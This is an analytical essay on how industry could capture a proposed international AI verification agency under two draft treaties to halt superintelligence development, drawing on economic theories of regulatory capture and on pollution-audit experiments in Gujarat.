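# Industry capture of an AI verification agency: dependence on developers' expertise, staff moves and industry money

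## The proposed agency and the ways industry could bend it

An AI verification agency would be captured by industry if its decisions repeatedly shifted, against its mandate, towards the interests of the AI companies it was meant to restrain. No such agency exists yet. Several groups have drafted treaties to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at every mental task), and such a halt needs an international agency to set technical limits on AI development and check that states keep them. The agency would supervise frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, and would have to learn much of how to do its work from them.

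### Two draft treaties

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier of two detailed drafts, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all member states at the top. Under the conference, the agency would have a 15-seat Executive Council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected seats, and a Technical Secretariat led by a Director-General.

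The later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. It replaces the agency with a Coalition Technical Body, also under a Director-General. Its Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Both drafts have fifteen articles, and much of the wording is the same. Both are meant as illustrations, with best-guess numbers and many details left to future annexes.

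Both drafts limit AI training by the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until its output fits the training data. Below 10²² FLOP, a company may train without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, its government must report the run in advance, and the agency can refuse it. Above 10²⁴, training is illegal. A separate ceiling of 10²³ applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty.

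Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Developers have recently trained models with more computation than the ceiling allows. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its V3 model, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ by 2025.

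Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so these thresholds limit computation instead. Someone must therefore keep judging whether the thresholds still fit the danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years under the treaty, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. Both drafts ban the research that drives this trend, but Scher and colleagues expect that some progress may continue anyway. To the extent that it does, an unrevised limit becomes looser every year, and an agency that is slow to revise it helps developers even if it never rules in their favour.

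### Decisions left to officials

The drafts leave officials a good deal of discretion, meaning room to decide case by case, and they distribute it in different ways.

| Decision | International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition Technical Body |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the training thresholds | Secretariat proposes, Council majority approves | Technical body decides, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
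| Emergency changes | Director-General alone, for 30 days, where inaction poses a security risk | The same |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Agency reviews; 30 days without a response count as approval unless it extends the time | US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Training techniques | No standing list | Technical body keeps a list of approved techniques |
| Carve-outs | Two-thirds vote of the Council | Technical body decides, subject to a veto |
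| Embedded auditors | Agency supplies them | United States and China supply them |
| Challenge inspections | Council majority | Consensus of the Council |

Under the book's draft, a training run becomes legal if the agency does not act within 30 days, so an agency with too few people who can read training code would end up allowing runs it had not reviewed. The agency can prevent this by giving notice that it needs more time, as often as it likes, but governments may appeal against excessive delay to the Director-General or the Council. Scher and colleagues reverse the default. Under their proposal, a run cannot start without two signatures, so a shortage of inspectors produces a queue. That protects the limit better, but companies in the queue would have good reason to offer the agency staff, software or simpler procedures to shorten it.

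The queue of runs to review could be long. MIRI notes that a well-funded university laboratory owns roughly sixteen H100s. A cluster of that size, running continuously, could finish about fifty runs of 10²² FLOP a year, and someone would have to review the code and data for each.

The Director-General's emergency power may offer some protection against capture, because an official who sees a danger can change a limit the same day, but the change lapses on the thirtieth day unless the Council approves it. The power would mostly be used to tighten limits, although the wording does not confine it to that. To get the old limit back, a developer would need the support of only one of two governments under the later draft, or of enough Council members to deny the change a majority under the earlier one.

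The list of approved techniques, which only Scher and colleagues propose, would require the most technical judgement. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only listed techniques, and inspectors check the training code against the list. Getting a method listed would be worth a lot to the company that developed it, and that company's engineers would be best able to vouch for it. Research limits raise the same difficulty. In both drafts, a Research Controls division sorts sensitive research into banned and merely controlled kinds, and can redraw the boundary at the request of researchers or organisations. The book's draft covers any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency. Scher and colleagues, who want to spare harmless work, cover training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation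 it takes. A method's inventor will usually know more than the official about whether its effect is significant or dramatic.

A carve-out permits an activity that a general limit would otherwise forbid. Both drafts provide for carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and a carve-out may allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP under oversight. The later draft is laxer, because its Coalition Technical Body could grant a carve-out on its own unless the United States or China objected, whereas the International Superintelligence Agency in the earlier draft would need ten of fifteen votes if the whole Council voted. Companies would have a strong incentive to describe a general model as a medical one to get a carve-out.

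Under *Article VII* of the book's draft, the agency's Technical Secretariat also chooses how to monitor the chips, with methods ranging from cameras and power measurements to rerunning a company's declared work. Chips must be shut off where those methods cannot give "sufficient assurance". A data centre owner loses money every day the chips are off, and its engineers know the building best.

Article IX of that draft lets the agency place embedded auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories, and turns what they learn into reports for the Executive Council. In challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspect sites, inspectors likewise pass on only what bears on the treaty, so somebody has to decide what is relevant. Few outsiders could question that decision, because the agency would keep detailed test results secret unless the Director-General thought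 that publishing them might reduce the chance of human extinction. Scher and colleagues do provide one check by requiring their technical body to give everything it receives to the United States and China, which run their own verification alongside it. Both governments could then compare a softened summary with the raw material.

### Knowledge, staff and money

Some concessions in these decisions could be justified, since the drafters want carve-outs for medicine and a developer may be right that a technique is safe. Capture, as defined, is a pattern of decisions that runs against the agency's mandate. To find such a pattern, an observer would have to compare many decisions with what a competent, disinterested expert would have decided. Economists have formal models of how these patterns arise. Developers could create one at an AI agency through its need for their knowledge, through its staff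 and through money.

The knowledge route starts from expertise dependence, a regulator's reliance on the firms it regulates for the knowledge it needs to judge them. This can lead to capture even when everyone acts in good faith. A reviewer who meets an unfamiliar method in a company's training code asks the company what it does, gets a plausible answer and has nobody else to ask. After a few hundred files, the agency has adopted the company's idea of what is normal. Few other people could help, since Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 in all. Both drafts try to counter this by letting the agency measure for itself. It can demand copies of a model saved during training, run its own tests on the finished model and repeat declared computations to see whether the results match. These measurements give the agency facts where it would otherwise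 have only the company's word, but people who understand frontier training have to design the tests, and most of them work, or have worked, for frontier developers.

Industry could also influence the agency through the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and its industry in either direction. A halt would change this movement in ways that existing regulators have not had to face. Scher and colleagues expect that some technical experts might lose their jobs because of the agreement, and they point to the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. A new agency short of expertise would be an obvious employer for laid-off AI researchers, who would bring their old colleagues' assumptions and perhaps still own shares in their former companies. Agency staff could also leave for industry, since the treaty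 would let companies keep selling access to existing models and they would still be hiring. The halt is also meant to end once research on keeping advanced AI to human intentions has a record of years of success, and an inspector who expects it to end has a reason to stay on good terms with the firms that would then expand.

Of the routes to capture, industry money is the most restricted on paper. Under the book's draft, member states fund the agency on a scale derived from the UN's, and can add voluntary sums for safety research and for helping one another build capacity. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the members of the Executive Council pay, initially the United States and China. Neither budget includes fees from developers, so no company could threaten to take its business elsewhere. But the funding clauses contain no rule on help in kind, such as free computing time, monitoring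 software or special access to models, which an agency with a tight budget would find hard to refuse. Companies can also spend money to influence the governments that vote in the Council.

### Pressure from governments

Such lobbying leads to a different problem, state pressure. States appoint the Director-General, set the budget and vote on the limits, so they could bend the agency for reasons unrelated to any company's profit. A government might want lenient treatment for a military data centre, or harsh treatment for a rival's. The usual remedies for industry capture do little to prevent this. A ban on inspectors joining AI companies, for example, would not stop a minister from telephoning the agency to ask for such treatment.

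Scher and colleagues have built their draft around this kind of distrust. Each power's inspector must sign off the other's training runs, so an American developer that had won over every official in Washington would still need a Chinese signature. This protects strongly against capture in decisions on single runs, but less so where both sides gain from the same relaxation. A higher threshold, a longer list of permitted techniques or a generous exemption would please developers in both countries, and neither side's suspicion of the other's runs would give it a reason to object. Scher and colleagues argue that their agreement can withstand short-term pressure to relax thresholds because changes need consensus in the Council. That holds for amendments to the main text, but their article on revisions lets the technical body change definitions and methods subject to a veto, and the thresholds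 appear to fall under this easier procedure. If so, a looser threshold would stand unless one of the two governments acted to stop it.

Rivalry can also shield a violator. Under the earlier draft, a bare majority of the Council could order a challenge inspection over the host's objection. The later draft requires consensus, so the United States or China could block a visit to a site on its own soil. A developer with friends in its national government could therefore gain the same protection indirectly, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had captured the state or the state was using the company.

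### Rules on the agency's own staff

Neither draft has a rule on conflicts of interest among the agency's staff or on the jobs they may take afterwards. None of the fifteen articles in either text requires an inspector to declare shares in a frontier developer, stand aside from a decision about a former employer (recusal) or wait a fixed time before joining a company (a cooling-off period). The staff's duties are mainly about secrecy. They must protect commercial and state secrets, and under the later draft inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training facility. The Director-General serves four years, renewable once, and can be recalled by the Council. Both drafts provide for monitoring where people work, but this applies to researchers with experience in restricted fields, in case they return to that research.

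The drafters could fairly answer that such rules belong in an annex. They point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and staff regulations could also be set later. The omission doesn't show that anyone considered such rules and rejected them. Still, both texts specify a limit of 20 challenge inspections per country a year, a 36-hour deadline for acknowledging a complaint and a suggested 12 hours for reaching a chip cluster from an airport. Their detailed provisions deal almost entirely with catching states and companies that cheat, and hardly at all with the inspectors.

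## Theories of how regulators are captured

The draft treaties lack conflict-of-interest rules. How much this matters depends on how capture happens, since a rule that works against one cause can be useless against another. Some economists and lawyers trace capture to firms that want protective rules, and others to officials who hide damaging facts or hope for a job in industry. Others trace it to overload or a shared outlook, which can lead to capture without anyone acting dishonestly.

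### Industries that seek regulation

The modern theory dates from 1971, when George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but later writers have identified the idea with him.

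Stigler began by listing what a government can offer an industry: money, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitutes (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine) and price fixing. A subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it, so an industry with political power will usually prefer a barrier to entry. By 1971 the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which decides whether to insure new banks, had cut the rate of entry into banking by 60%.

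Stigler asked why voters put up with quotas on imported oil, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He thought a direct and informed vote would have rejected them. But no single driver lost enough to make the subject worth studying, while the oil companies had strong reason to organise. A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can supply both. An essay in ProMarket (2021), the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists jobs after politics among the rewards an organised industry can offer.

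Stigler's most convincing test concerned trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, and the railways wanted tight limits because trucks were taking their short-distance traffic. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, Stigler found higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the railways' average haul was longer and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He admitted that the results of a second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and vets, were not robust. Another ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

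The truck limits also show that a captured regulator can be strict, since the railways wanted strict rules for another industry. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman defends Stigler's broader insight in less absolute terms. Peltzman points out that even rules with real health or safety benefits can protect large firms from competition. Established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and the high administrative costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller American banks to leave the market.

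The approval procedures in the draft treaties could have a similar effect. A large company with a permits department could handle the review of training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP more easily than a university laboratory with sixteen chips, and might welcome a procedure that burdened small rivals. But Stigler noted that political decisions often favour small firms more than a market would. Under the original oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%.

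Stigler thought it useless to preach to commissioners about their duty. He wrote that reformers who wanted a different regulator would have to change its political support and reward commissioners in ways unrelated to their services to the industry. His advice does not explain what happens inside an agency, in particular how officials can favour a firm while the politicians who oversee them are watching.

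### Officials who can hide what they learn

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modelled a legislature, an agency and a firm with a monopoly. This description follows the working paper in which they first set out the model (Laffont and Tirole 1988). The firm's costs depend on how hard its managers work to reduce them and on its technology, which is either good or poor. The firm knows which it is, but the legislature does not. The agency investigates and with some probability finds proof of the firm's technology. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and report that it found none.

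A firm with good technology profits when the agency stays silent about it. If the legislature knew, it would pay only enough to compensate the managers for their effort. When the legislature has no proof, the firm can pose as one with poor technology, meet the easier cost target with less effort and keep the difference, which economists call a rent. The rent is ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ), where *e* is the effort the legislature expects from a firm with poor technology, ψ(e) is the burden of that effort on the managers, and Δβ is the cost advantage of the good technology. The firm would spend up to this amount to keep the agency quiet.

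Secretly rewarding an official costs a firm more than the reward is worth to the official, because bribes risk prosecution and a lavish dinner is worth less to the guest than its price in cash. Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars for every dollar's worth of benefit the official receives. The legislature can therefore keep the agency honest by paying it a bonus for reporting evidence the firm wants hidden. The bonus must equal the rent, meaning the extra profit the firm would lose if the evidence were reported, divided by 1 + λ. If the rent were $10 million and the firm had to spend $2 for each dollar of benefit, the bonus would have to be $5 million. Few public bodies could pay their inspectors that much.

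So the legislature also reduces what the firm gains from the agency's silence. The firm's rent grows with the effort the legislature expects from a firm with poor technology, so the legislature expects less and moves closer to simply reimbursing that firm's costs. The firm then does less to cut them, and the public bears the loss. Another remedy is to reduce the agency's discretion, which Laffont and Tirole measure by how far decisions depend on its reports. In the extreme case, the legislature offers only terms that suit good technology, and a firm with poor technology has to close. A firm with good technology then gains nothing by posing as inefficient, so it has no reason to buy the agency's silence. This option becomes more attractive as interest groups become more powerful.

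A flat ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP resembles the shutdown case, since no favourable report on a company's safety practices could make such a run legal. Carve-outs and approved techniques would make decisions depend on reports again. The comparison is also limited because a closed firm in the model stays closed, whereas a developer could break a ban in secret, and an inspector who found the hidden run would have something extremely valuable to conceal. Laffont and Tirole also assume a legislature that seeks the public good. They call this an oversimplification, and it would be an even bolder assumption about a council of rival governments. Their main results depend on evidence that can prove a claim, as a chip log might. An inspector's opinion that a new training method is not "significant" is much harder to prove false.

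Paying for damaging findings can also backfire. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled a scheme in which governments license private regulators to supervise AI companies. Each regulator chooses between costly, high-quality testing and cheap testing that detects nothing, and the companies see that choice before deciding whether to develop their systems safely. If the government pays only for violations caught, good testing deters violations, so the regulator earns no bounty and has no reason to keep paying for good tests. Bova and colleagues found that it works better to pay regulators unless they miss a violation they should have caught. Because someone else must be able to find the missed violations, they also call for a vigilant government regulator.

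### Jobs after office

A company that cannot safely pay an official may be able to hire them after they leave office. Brezis and Weiss (1997) call it an implicit bribe when that job pays more than the regulator could otherwise earn. Under the quid pro quo hypothesis, regulators are lenient toward firms that may later hire them.

A company's promise to reward a lenient official with a job is hard to enforce, since no court would uphold it and the company could forget the favour once it had its permit. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why officials might trust the promise anyway. In their model, a long-lived firm meets a series of experts, each of whom serves for a short time and may hide evidence that a product is unsafe. Later experts can't learn from a bribe, which has to stay secret, but they can see when the firm hires a lenient expert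 and conclude that leniency pays. The firm can also tell a court that it wanted the person's skills. No explicit deal is needed. The promise is credible if the firm is patient enough and deals with the agency often, because its reputation for rewarding friends is then worth more than the salary it would save by breaking its word. Both conditions would hold for an international agency that dealt constantly with a handful of large companies.

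An example with invented figures shows how the temptation to be lenient depends on the rules. An inspector at a verification agency finds an irregularity in a company's training records. She has a 10% chance of a later job in the industry if she reports it and a 20% chance if she lets it pass. The job would be worth $3 million more to her, over her career, than staying at the agency. Letting the irregularity pass therefore adds ten percentage points to her chance of gaining $3 million, for an expected gain of $300,000.

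Suppose the agency sends a second, independent inspector to repeat some of the visits, and the first inspector loses a career worth $1 million if this back-check exposes her. With a 10% chance of a back-check, her expected loss is $100,000, which does not deter her. At 40% the loss is $400,000, more than the $300,000 she stands to gain. She would be indifferent at 30%, assuming that she weighs only money and that a back-check always uncovers the truth. Real back-checks miss things, so the agency would need to do them more often than that.

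A cooling-off period reduces her gain from leniency. If she must wait a year before joining the company, and this cuts the value of the job by a fifth, to $2.4 million, the gain falls to $240,000. That is still enough to tempt her if the chance of a back-check is only 10%, but a 24% chance would now be enough to deter her, where 30% was needed before. A Laffont and Tirole bonus for reporting the irregularity could also outweigh the temptation. With a 10% chance of a back-check and no waiting period, the bonus would have to be just over $200,000.

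De Chiara and Schwarz propose a more selective rule, which would bar experts from industry jobs only if they reported no evidence against the firm. The inspector in the example would then lose any chance of the industry job if she let the irregularity pass, and keep her 10% chance if she reported it. De Chiara and Schwarz find this rule usually more efficient than barring everybody, since the firm can still hire skilled people who were tough on it. They argue that the length of a cooling-off period should also depend on the expert's report, and caution against one length for many industries. However, their rule would be awkward under a treaty that most companies obeyed, because most honest inspectors would have nothing to report and would lose their industry prospects along with the dishonest ones. De Chiara and Schwarz also find that where the firm's own conduct affects whether the product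 is safe, the rule gives the firm a reason to invest less in safety, because it can hire only experts who found something wrong.

All this assumes that companies prefer lenient inspectors. Under the schooling hypothesis, they hire former regulators for their expertise, so the prospect of a job makes regulators work harder and learn more. In the example, the inspector's incentive reverses if strictness raises her chance of a job to 20% and leniency leaves it at 10%. Letting the irregularity pass then costs her $300,000 in expected earnings, even without a back-check. A one-year wait would reduce that cost to $240,000, weakening her incentive to be strict. A cooling-off period can therefore help or harm, depending on which hypothesis fits the job, and statistical studies of regulators who moved to industry give evidence for both.

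Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, gives formal reasons for the optimistic view of the revolving door. Skills that a regulator learns to impress industry can also make her better at regulating, and she may be more aggressive to show firms her ability. Che also argues that even the hope of a corrupt deal can be useful. An official has to find a violation before she can sell her silence, so she searches harder, and since some deals fall through, the government learns of violations it would otherwise have missed. An agency set up to prevent a catastrophe could hardly rely on that, since the deals that succeeded would hide the violations that mattered most.

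*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant 1995) finds a different benefit in utilities such as power companies. If managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together, firms have little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and the prospect of later jobs can sustain cooperation between the two sides and so improve the firms' performance. Electricity customers gain when a utility builds a better plant, but an agency that exists to stop companies building more powerful AI would not count more investment in frontier development as a success. For that agency, this benefit would mostly be irrelevant or even harmful.

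### Overload and shared outlook

Firms can also capture an agency by overwhelming it with information, without offering its staff anything. Wendy Wagner (2010) calls this information capture in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, a study of how American agencies write rules. An agency must consider the comments it receives and answer the significant ones, or a court may strike the rule down, but the law does little to stop a company from sending thousands of pages of technical detail. The company knows the subject and can afford the lawyers. Officials spend their time on its material, and groups with less money give up trying to follow the argument. This can happen even when every document is accurate.

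A company could overwhelm the agency's reviewers by filing many runs at once, each with a mass of code and data. The rule in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft that counts 30 days of silence as approval could invite this tactic, since runs would be approved if reviewers fell too far behind. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a flood of filings would instead delay everyone's runs, which might suit a company that wanted to hold up its rivals. Limiting the length of each filing, or charging a fee that rose with its size, would make the tactic harder to use. Rules about what inspectors do after leaving the agency would have no effect on it.

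Overload is worse where officials depend on the industry's own methods. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments struggle to turn legal duties into technical requirements for AI, and that almost all of them have therefore turned to standard-setting organisations outside government. Industry then makes choices about values that elected governments should make. They propose a market of licensed private regulators, whose services AI companies would have to buy. Regulators that depend on these companies' fees would have reason to please them. Clark works for Anthropic, a frontier developer that such a scheme would presumably cover.

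James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) describes three kinds of influence that officials may not notice. Officials can adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, defer to those they regard as richer, cleverer or more successful, and listen to those they know socially. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American regulators accepted the bankers' view that financial innovation and light supervision served the public. Kwak argues that shared identity, status and relationships help explain this, and that these influences matter most when a question is complex and the public interest is open to dispute.

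Both conditions would hold at an AI agency. A reviewer who has the same degree as a developer's engineers, uses the same vocabulary and admires their published work may find their arguments more natural than those of a diplomat or a campaigner. The opposite bias is also possible. An agency set up to halt superintelligence would probably attract researchers who had left AI companies out of alarm, and their loyalties might make them suspicious of every application, including harmless ones. Because the influence Kwak describes needs no reward, neither a cooling-off period nor a ban on owning shares would remove it. Hiring people from varied professions, and having somebody argue the opposing case before a major decision, would address it more directly.

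### Telling capture from other failures

Because capture can take many forms, critics can easily see it wherever a regulator makes a decision that a company likes. In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warn that scholars and commentators diagnose it too readily, often on thin evidence. They propose that anyone alleging capture should first say what the public interest requires, in a form that others could challenge, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests. The person should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

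If the agency raised the threshold for reporting a training run after lobbying by developers, the developers' approval alone would do little to prove capture. The agency might have learned that small runs were harmless, or it might have had too few reviewers to check them. A critic would have to show that the old threshold protected the public better, and that the developers' efforts, rather than the evidence or the staff shortage, caused the change. The treaty's stated mandate would help a critic judge which threshold was better, because it defines the agency's purpose more clearly than most laws do.

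Carpenter and Moss's test requires intent, so it is narrower than a definition based only on decisions. For example, an agency that depends on a company's expertise can make decisions that go against its mandate even if the company never tried to influence it. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, that would be a failure but not capture. The distinction matters in practice because a penalty for improper lobbying would not give the agency independent expertise.

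Mistaking another failure for capture can lead to the wrong remedy. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2007) models regulators who care about the public but also want to avoid criticism, so they make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and mistakes hidden. Using data on US state commissions that regulate electricity companies, Leaver rejects the capture hypothesis and finds results consistent with this explanation. An AI agency staffed by such people might approve doubtful runs to avoid loud complaints from rejected companies, even if no inspector wanted a job with them. The two explanations can be hard to separate in practice, because Laffont and Tirole had also listed refraining from public criticism of an agency among the favours an industry can offer it.

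Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with a replacement, from weak capture, where industry has reduced the benefit of a rule that still does some good. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that large technology companies are likely to shape any rules made for them, partly because agencies must turn to the industry for expertise, and that general laws, applied by courts, would usually serve better. The risk of capture supports this conclusion only if the captured rules would be worse than general law, which for a dangerous training run offers mostly compensation after the harm. If superintelligence could kill everyone, as the drafters of the two treaties believe, even a weakly captured agency that stopped most such runs would be worth having. Someone who thinks the danger is remote could reasonably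 side with Dickinson.

### Incentives under a halt

A halt would change what each industry wanted from the agency. Companies that already had powerful models would keep their market, while no newcomer could legally train a rival. Stigler argued that every industry with enough political power seeks this kind of control over entry. The companies might still oppose the halt because they would lose the profits they had hoped to make from better models, but once it was in force they would have some reason to defend the ban on new training. They would probably lobby for exceptions that helped only them, such as a higher ceiling on further training of old models.

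Their support for the ban would agree with the agency's mandate, so it would not be capture. Other industries would have less reason to support strictness. Chip makers would want thresholds and carve-outs that kept demand high. Data-centre operators would prefer monitoring that never required them to switch the machines off, and makers of permitted AI, such as medical or driving systems, would want their fields defined broadly. By Stigler's logic, each would fight hardest over the few clauses that affected its income, while the public, with a small and uncertain stake in any one clause, would give them little attention.

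With frontier training banned, developers would also need fewer of the specialists the agency employed, and pay for their skills would probably fall. If the industry job in the example were worth an extra $1 million rather than $3 million, the gain from leniency would be $100,000, which a 10% chance of a back-check would exactly cancel. A shrinking company's promise of a job would also be less believable. By De Chiara and Schwarz's reasoning, the most credible offers would come from firms that expected to prosper throughout the halt and dealt with inspectors every month, which suggests chip makers and data-centre operators. A cooling-off rule limited to AI developers would not cover jobs at those firms.

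The schooling effect would weaken in the same areas. Inspectors would have career reasons to learn how to trace chips, measure power use or audit a data centre, because employers would still pay for those skills. They would have much less reason to master the latest training methods, which nobody outside the agency could legally use at scale. But the officials who decide which techniques to approve and which research to ban would need that knowledge, so the agency would have to pay for it itself.

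This effect could weaken if inspectors expected the halt to end. An inspector who saw an even chance that frontier training would resume in time for her to benefit might value the $3 million job at half that amount. Leniency towards a developer would then be worth $150,000 to her, more than the expected loss from a 10% chance of a back-check. The temptation would grow as the end of the halt approached, so the agency would need the most frequent back-checks when governments were preparing to lift it.

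## Experiments and reviews on who pays for audits and research

Laffont and Tirole, like De Chiara and Schwarz, treat an inspector's honesty as something that pay and supervision can change. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested that idea on working auditors in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Research on accountants, bond ratings and drug trials adds evidence about judgements that nobody can check with an instrument.

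### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. The auditors had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and report to the plant and the regulator. The formal safeguards were strong. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors presumably made up some of their readings.

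Duflo and colleagues studied all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 to a reformed audit system and left 240 under the old one. Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits then remeasured a random fifth of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

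Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also measured a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this could happen. For fine particles in chimney gas, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where 19% of the back-checks fell. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

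The reform cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Several audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the reformed plants, so better firms joining the reform cannot explain the difference. Some false reporting continued, with auditors at reformed plants still putting 39% of the particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants' pollution was also on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread). The estimate drops to 0.14 if the most extreme 0.5% of readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the law hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which rarely punished small violations. It threatened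 closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases when a plant exceeded it tenfold. Honest reports from an AI agency would likewise change companies' behaviour only to the extent that governments punished the violations they reported.

Because the researchers introduced the first three parts of the reform together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but they had no random comparison for that step. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, auditors who receive a higher fee could still take side payments, and back-checks do little if a plant can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. The researchers estimate the cost at about $1,300 a plant and, on assumptions they call strong,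 the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade after two years if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

Much of an AI inspector's work resembles reading a pollution meter. A second team can recount the chips, recheck the power records or rerun a declared computation, and the agency could pay inspectors based on how closely the two results agree. It could also look for declared training runs that cluster just below 10²⁴ FLOP. Clustering alone would prove little, since an honest company might also train right up to the limit. In Gujarat, only the back-checks ruled out that explanation.

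Approving a training technique or granting a carve-out is harder to check. Two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a method is dangerous, and later measurements may not settle it. Duflo and colleagues mention a proposal from economic theory that might help, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. An AI agency could insert a banned method into a sample of training code and see which reviewers caught it. This would test whether reviewers notice known dangers, but not how well they judge new methods.

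A Gujarat auditor's fee was about $900, while a frontier developer could offer an inspector thousands of times as much, so a one-in-five chance of a back-check might deter that inspector far less. Random assignment also requires enough qualified people. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, and more wanted to join the reform than it could take. An AI agency drawing on a small pool of specialists might often assign a company's former employee to inspect it. Duflo and colleagues add that longer assignments may suit work where an auditor needs time to learn the client's books, and the same presumably applies to a developer's code.

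### Choosing where to inspect

A companion experiment to the Gujarat reform tested inspections that did not depend on the regulator's choice. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate at which the regulator's own staff inspected a group of plants, and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that inspectors were more than twice as likely to visit these plants and to cite them for violations, but no more likely to find extreme polluters, which emitted at least five times the standard. The average visit in this group cost a plant about half as much as a normal one, because random visits seldom reached the worst offenders.

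When officials chose which plants to inspect, half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that these inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

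For an AI agency, this is evidence against replacing officials' judgement with a lottery. An official who notices an odd pattern of chip purchases should be free to act on it. The same freedom would let a captured official avoid a friendly company, a danger the experiment was not designed to measure. Reserving some visits for a random draw would limit that danger, because no official could then promise a company that it would not be visited. If the Gujarat ratio held, 15 chosen visits and five random ones would still achieve about five-sixths as much as 20 chosen visits.

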